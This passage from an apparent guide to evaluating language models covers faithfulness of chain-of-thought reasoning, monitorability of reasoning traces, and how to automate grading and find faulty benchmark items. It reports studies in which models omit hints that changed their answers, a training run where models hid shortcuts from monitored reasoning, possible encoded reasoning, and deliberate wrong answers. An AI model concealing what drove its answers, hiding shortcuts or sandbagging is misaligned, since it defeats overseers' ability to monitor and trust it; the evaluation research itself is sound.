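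Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that step-by-step reasoning and explanations written after the answer were about equally useful for predicting a model's answers. They collected both from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on yes/no questions that require general knowledge. A second model then predicted how the first would answer an altered version of each question, with and without the reasoning or explanation. Step-by-step reasoning raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points, and explanations after the answer raised it by 31.5. For a stronger predictor, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. People also predicted better when they had an explanation.

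The result comes from older models, and something that helps predict an answer didn't necessarily cause it. But it is a good reason to collect both the reasoning and the later explanation. If both contain 1/(2 × 3), the reviewer has a clear candidate cause to test. If the explanation cites something else, such as a half-remembered formula, the reviewer has two candidates, and at least one of them probably didn't produce the answer.

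The evaluator can also test the reasoning by editing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. For the half-life item, the evaluator could give the model its own working with the last line corrected to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 and ask it to finish. If it still chose 1/6, the written calculation probably didn't decide the answer.

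### Experiments with planted cues

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. Researchers usually can't check this because they don't know the real cause, so they introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question normally, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the cue presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the cue.

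Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young recounts, they added biases to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts a supposed expert suggested an answer, and in others the position of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the biases in their step-by-step explanations.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, detailed solution isn't evidence that the reasoning is complete.

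Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint only moved that option to position A and rarely changed an answer. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

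| Hint pointing to a wrong option | Changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this letter | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this letter | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't consistently better. Models of similar size differed widely, which suggests that training matters more than size.

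A reminder of an earlier answer can push a model towards that answer, and its written reasoning usually won't mention this (see the low rate in the first row). The repeats should therefore start in new conversations, and an evaluator shouldn't paste the original wrong answer into the prompt that asks for fresh reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this experiment, compared with 39% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Changing the grading method alone raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, when Young first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. Evaluators therefore can't use any single percentage from these studies as the rate at which a given model's account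 is complete, but the studies do show that models leave out a cause of their answer often enough for evaluators to expect it.

Other work suggests that models acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models followed hints appealing to their tendency to please the user 45.5% of the time, more than any other kind, but acknowledged these hints in only 43.6% of cases. Young cites a study of logical puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern is general, experiments with wrong hints may overstate how completely models report what they used.

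### Two objections to these experiments

These experiments can mistake a chance change of answer for the effect of a hint. In Young's design, each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each hint. If a model's answer to a question varies between runs, it might switch to the hinted option by chance, and its reasoning would then have no influence to mention. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and by including only questions that the model gets right without the hint.

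A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without being false. A model may weigh a professor's opinion together with its own calculation but write down only the calculation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) investigated this by sampling many answers to the same question with a hint and checking whether any answer that followed the hint also mentioned it. With 16 such answers per question, the share of questions with at least one mention of the professor hint rose to nearly 90% for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two other models. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in data attached to the question or in a visual pattern.

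Reading several of the model's accounts of the same error is worthwhile, because one may mention something the others omit. But some influences may never appear in the text, however many samples the evaluator reads. Real tests contain many of these, such as an option that is longer than the rest or a correct answer that is often in the same position. Shuffling and removing the options can reveal such influences.

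A model may also give a wrong answer deliberately, and its written reasoning may not reveal this.

### Full traces, summaries or nothing

A reasoning model can write a reasoning trace before the reply that the user sees, and the trace often mentions a hint that the reply leaves out. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its replies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, and only the reply did in 0.5%.

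These figures are rough, because a keyword can appear in a trace without any acknowledgement that it affected the answer, but the gap is far too large for this to explain. An evaluator who can read only the reply will miss many influences that are visible in the trace.

Open-weight models usually provide the full reasoning trace, and an evaluator who runs one directly can save all of it. Developers of leading closed models generally withhold the raw trace from ordinary users and return a summary or just the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for this. Competitors could use raw traces to train their own models, and a trace can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

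Some outside evaluators get access to a model's raw reasoning. Developers in a pilot risk assessment by METR gave it this access under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces for specific safety checks. Davies and Bearman want developers to offer such access to qualified third parties, including governments and accredited researchers, but most people who build multiple-choice tests won't qualify.

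| What the evaluator receives | How to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Find the first wrong step and compare it with the reply | May still omit the real cause |
| Summary | Look for the general approach | May drop or smooth over the wrong step |
| Answer only | Ask for reasoning in the reply | The model may have settled its answer in hidden reasoning |

The last row affects step 3 of the procedure. If a model reasons in a hidden trace and then writes numbered steps in its reply, it may have chosen its answer in the trace, even though the steps appear before the answer letter. In practice, the evaluator then has another explanation written after the answer. Some products let users switch off the hidden reasoning, but this may change the answer for the reasons given above. The evaluator should therefore record whether the saved text is a trace, a summary or part of the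 reply.

### Newer models and the effects of training

Full traces may also be getting less informative. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it judged the model's reasoning legible and free of spontaneous concealment.

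These assessments concern safety monitoring, but they are also relevant to diagnosing wrong answers. If a model can solve a half-life problem without writing anything down, the steps it writes may not have contributed to its answer. Written reasoning is more likely to be informative on problems the model can't solve without it.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a readable account can mislead. The model may have settled on its answer first and then justified it. It may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader can't see. Each requires a different test. Researchers plant cues to detect the first, alter or remove reasoning to detect the second, and paraphrase the reasoning to detect the third. If the answer gets worse after a paraphrase that preserves the meaning,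 the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

Training can make a model more likely to omit its shortcuts from its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

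In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty was responsible. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Google avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, according to a passage from the same report in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Training can also make a model more likely to acknowledge cues that influenced it. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to do this, and its rate of acknowledgement rose from 8% to 42%. They then trained the model on tasks that rewarded it for following misleading cues, and the rate reached 94%. Without the first stage, the rate after the same reward training was only 10%.

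An evaluator normally can't tell which kind of training a model has had. If one model's reasoning mentions a shortcut and another's doesn't, the second may have learned to leave it out. Counting the causes that models state is therefore a poor way to compare them.

### Using explanations to make predictions

Despite these gaps, models' explanations contain real information about how they behave. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a two-way decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If the predictions are right a share a₀ of the time without the explanation and a₁ with it, the explanation's value is

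gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

This has the same form as the correction for guessing. If prediction accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, the explanation would have supplied 7 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 23%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. An evaluator should therefore ask the model that answered wrongly to explain its answer before asking a better model to guess what went wrong.

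Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. That sounded reasonable, but when Mayne and colleagues swapped the two groups, the model chose to swerve, which showed that the explanation was wrong.

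A model can also help design the test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to edit an input so that their answer would change, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models succeeded much more often. For a wrong multiple-choice answer, the evaluator could ask, "What is the smallest change to this question that would make you choose a different option?" then run the changed question in a new conversation.

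Written reasoning is therefore best used as a source of hypotheses. The model's 1/(2 × 3) gives the reviewer a specific mistake to look for, which is far more useful than having only the four answer options and a score of zero. The evidence for the diagnosis comes from follow-up tests. If the diagnosis is right, the model will answer 1/10 at 40 days, correct its answer when the evaluator supplies the halving rule, and keep the same answer when the evaluator supplies the count. If those predictions fail, the reviewer should drop the explanation, however sensible it sounds, and record the cause as unknown.

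## Deciding which tests to automate and how much human checking to keep

Someone writes the test items, and evaluation software runs them. A program can then score thousands of answers overnight, after which someone examines the failures. People are harder to replace at some of these stages than at others.

### What software can do at each stage

| Stage | What software can do | What people still do |
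|---|---|---|
| Writing items | Draft questions and search for copies online | Decide what to measure and check the targets |
| Running them | Send the prompts and save every reply | Check a small trial run |
| Scoring | Score binary, multiple-choice and keyword tests, and model-graded tests after validation | Validate the model grader, or score every answer in human review |
| Examining failures | Choose responses to read and suggest faults | Read them and decide the cause |

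Writing the tests is the hardest stage to automate. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026) points out that tasks have to reflect expertise in the subject, and that someone has to check whether the results support the claims made from them. Software can do more of the work when a formula gives the answer. For example, a short program could generate thousands of half-life items and calculate each target, but a person would still have to decide whether to include periods that aren't a whole number of half-lives.

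An automated run needs little attention once it works. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs and comparing the results with published scores, since a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. People often adjust the prompt at this point to improve the model's performance. The Network warns that tuning the prompt on the items used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result.

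On a small test, that split makes the final score less precise. If 125 of 500 items remain for the final run, a score of 80% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 with all 500. The Network notes that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a large test can set aside a much smaller share for tuning.

The Network calls an evaluation automated at the scoring stage if nobody directly judges whether individual answers are correct. Every method except human review can meet this definition.

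### The Network's guidance and NIST's draft

According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, mostly of capabilities. It covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but not how to build a test or interpret its results.

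The Network advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading when they design an evaluation. They should then check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If they use model graders, they should also consider using several graders or rubrics and measuring how well these agree. Evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare, and record the grader's replies as well as the tested model's.

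The guidance doesn't specify how large the human sample should be or what level of agreement a grader must reach. It also doesn't prioritize the recommendations for evaluators with little money.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but says they can't meet every objective. NIST released the guidance itself, NIST AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft as of early December.

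NIST considers automated benchmarks most effective for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*). They work less well for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve a person. The half-life item meets all three conditions. A question about the current UK prime minister is structured and verifiable, but someone has to update the target answer whenever the prime minister changes.

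Uplift studies, which test how much a system helps people do a task, need human participants as well as a scoring method. The Network's document excludes them, and NIST is dealing with them separately. NIST opened a draft on the subject for comment on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### How automation can change what a test measures

The Network warns that deciding to automate a test can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score. They may then use a convenient measure instead of the one they wanted.

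Suppose a school wants to know whether a model can teach exponential decay. A teacher needs several minutes to judge a lesson, while a program can check a fraction instantly, so the school tests whether the model can calculate fractions instead. The scores may be accurate, but a model that calculates fractions correctly can still teach exponential decay badly.

The same thing can happen when a team breaks a vague goal into checks. In Commey's example, a team wants a "helpful" chatbot and might define that as replying within five seconds, giving next steps the user can act on and avoiding jargon. Reply time is the easiest to measure, but a fast reply may not help anyone. Commey recommends automating as many checks as possible and having people judge the subjective qualities. This is a sensible way to save money if the team first writes down its goal and then looks for what the checks leave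 out.

Comparing automatic scores with human judgement can reveal this problem, but only if people judge how well the models meet the original goal. A teacher who checks whether the program marked each fraction correctly will nearly always agree with it, so the fraction scores need to be compared with the teacher's grades for whole lessons instead. If models with high fraction scores don't also give better lessons, the program is measuring the wrong thing, even if it marks fractions accurately.

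### An order for choosing a method

Once evaluators have settled what to measure, they can choose a method by asking these questions in order:

1. Can a program run the answer and test the outcome? If so, use an executable check.
2. Is there one short answer? Ask for it on a fixed final line and have a program compare it with the target. Use a yes/no or multiple-choice question if the real task is a choice between options.
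3. Is there a reference answer that a response can match in many wordings? Use a model grader that sees the reference.
4. Can experts write a rubric? Use a model grader with the rubric after experts have validated its verdicts. If they can't write one, have people grade the answers.
5. What would a wrong score cost? Use the answer to decide how much human checking to keep.

The early questions lead to methods that require little judgement during scoring. The choice of method ends at question 1 for a half-life function and at question 2 for the fraction 1/8. A grader with a reference answer can score a one-sentence explanation of why 1/8 remains. A lesson on decay needs a rubric, and perhaps a teacher to review it. Commey similarly recommends fixed checks for structured output such as code, and a rubric with a human or model grader for open prose.

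Evidence from RAND, a US research organisation, supports using a model at question 4. In several cases, a model grader with a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and used less than a thousandth of the time and money. This is a strong argument against paying non-experts to apply a rubric, but it doesn't show that a model can replace experts.

RAND also found that splitting the grading into separate criteria, which Dubois and colleagues suggest may help, consistently did worse than simpler approaches.

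The kind of grading error matters as well as the number. In a test for dangerous chemistry skills, a false fail makes a model look safer than it is, so human reviewers should concentrate on answers marked as fails. For a company choosing a system to advise its customers, false passes are the greater risk, so reviewers should read more of the answers marked as passes. A team comparing two versions of a prompt can often accept some grading errors if they affect both versions about equally.

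### A mixed pipeline for 1,000 answers

One test can combine several methods. Suppose a model writes 1,000 open answers, each ending with a final line in a fixed format. A program passes the 600 answers whose final line matches the target. Two model graders from different developers, each given the reference answer, grade the other 400. Their grades match on 340 answers and differ on 60.

People read the 60 disagreements and 50 answers chosen at random from the remaining 940. At three minutes each, these 110 answers take 5.5 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. The evaluator also has to validate the graders. If people grade 200 answers to do this, the first run takes another 10 hours, but later runs with similar models can reuse the result.

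This pipeline misses any mistake that both graders make, and the number of disagreements is a poor guide to how many of these there are. If each grader is wrong on about 32 of the 400 answers (8%), independently of the other, they will disagree on about 60 and share about three mistakes. If each is wrong on 60 answers, and 30 of those are the same answers, they will still disagree on 60 but share 30 mistakes.

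The random sample can reveal these shared mistakes, but its chance of doing so depends on which answers it is drawn from. A sample of 50 from all 940 answers has about a 19% chance of including none of the 30 mistakes. That chance falls below 1% if all 50 come from the 340 answers on which the graders agree.

Nobody would then read any of the 600 answers that matched the target. A match on a fixed final line is usually reliable, but wrong targets can still cause false passes. If 12 of the 600 were false passes, reading 50 of the answers would add 2.5 hours and still miss all 12 about 35% of the time. This extra reading is most worthwhile when nobody has audited the answer key, and the readers must check the target itself, not just whether the response matches it.

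A small sample can also easily miss rare but serious faults. On a medical test, five of the 940 answers might name the right drug on the final line but recommend a dangerous dose earlier. A random sample of 50 answers would miss all five about 76% of the time. If such a fault matters, the evaluator should search for it directly, for example with a model grader that checks only doses.

Evaluators can also use the random sample to correct the final score. The Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which adjusts an automatically graded score by the average difference between human and automatic grades in a sample. Suppose people read 50 of the 340 agreed verdicts and find three undeserved passes and one undeserved fail. The net excess is two passes in 50, or about 14 in 340, so the evaluator should lower the overall score by about 1.4 points. With such a small sample, the right correction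 could be anything from a rise of about one point to a fall of nearly four. The 60 disagreements don't enter this calculation because people have already replaced those verdicts.

### Finding faulty items in transcripts

Software can also look for faults in the test itself. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026) examined how well models find such faults by reading agents' transcripts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned for four kinds of fault in benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research.

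Human reviewers then graded a sample of the transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a fault that affected whether the agent passed). Grades of 2 and 3 counted as faults. In the table, a transcript counts as flagged if either scanner flagged it.

| Fault | Faulty transcripts that the scanners flagged | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach the answer without doing the task | 75% | 37% |
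| The required answer format was unclear | 61% | 30% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 58% |
| A tool failed | 78% | 15% |

The scanners found most of the known faults, but for three of the four kinds, most of their flags were false alarms. A person would have to check about seven tool-failure flags to find one real fault. The detection rates are also uncertain, especially for tool failures, where reviewers confirmed only ten cases.

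A stricter rule, which averaged the two scanners' grades and rounded down, made the flags more reliable but missed more faults. For answers that the agent could reach, people confirmed 64% of the flags, but the scanners caught only 39% of the faulty transcripts.

Some of the confirmed faults would be hard to find from scores alone. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three programs and report the labels on the final graph, but it read the labels in the plotting code without running all three. In another task, the expected answer was "blue", and the benchmark rejected "light blue" and the code for a matching colour.

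Many false alarms came from scanners that misinterpreted the task. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves some software for the agent to install, but GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a tool failure. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 mistook details the simulated customer gave in conversation for leaked answers, while Sonnet 4.6 did not. Describing the benchmark's design in the scanner's prompt might prevent some of these errors, and newer models may also do better. The researchers made only limited attempts to improve the scanners and regard their results as a reasonable lower bound.

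The detection rates may still be overestimates, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading these transcripts. If a scanner missed a subtle fault, the reviewer may have missed it too, and the fault would not count against the scanner. Blind grading, which Dubois and colleagues recommend, would reduce this risk.

The study also calculates how many transcripts someone must check before a clean result means much. Suppose a share p of the transcripts are faulty and the reader catches a share s of the faults. The chance of finding none in n transcripts is

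(1 − ps)ⁿ.

To rule out a fault rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a person who catches 80% of faults needs to read about 75 transcripts. A scanner that catches half of the faults needs to read about 120. GPT-5.4 alone caught only 25% of the format faults, so it would need to read about 240. These figures assume that people check every flag and remove the false alarms.

The researchers also tried two of the scanners on structured tests. The guessing scanner flagged most GPQA items because each has only a few options, which a test builder would already know. The format scanner was more useful. It found no problem with GPQA's instructions, but flagged many multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because they didn't make clear whether to give a letter, the full option or several answers.

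Scanners can't find a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as an error in the scoring program. They can also miss a leaked answer. When the researchers planted the correct solution where an agent could read it, the agent often worked on the task anyway, and the transcript rarely showed clearly that the solution had been available. Someone has to inspect the test's code and files to find these faults.
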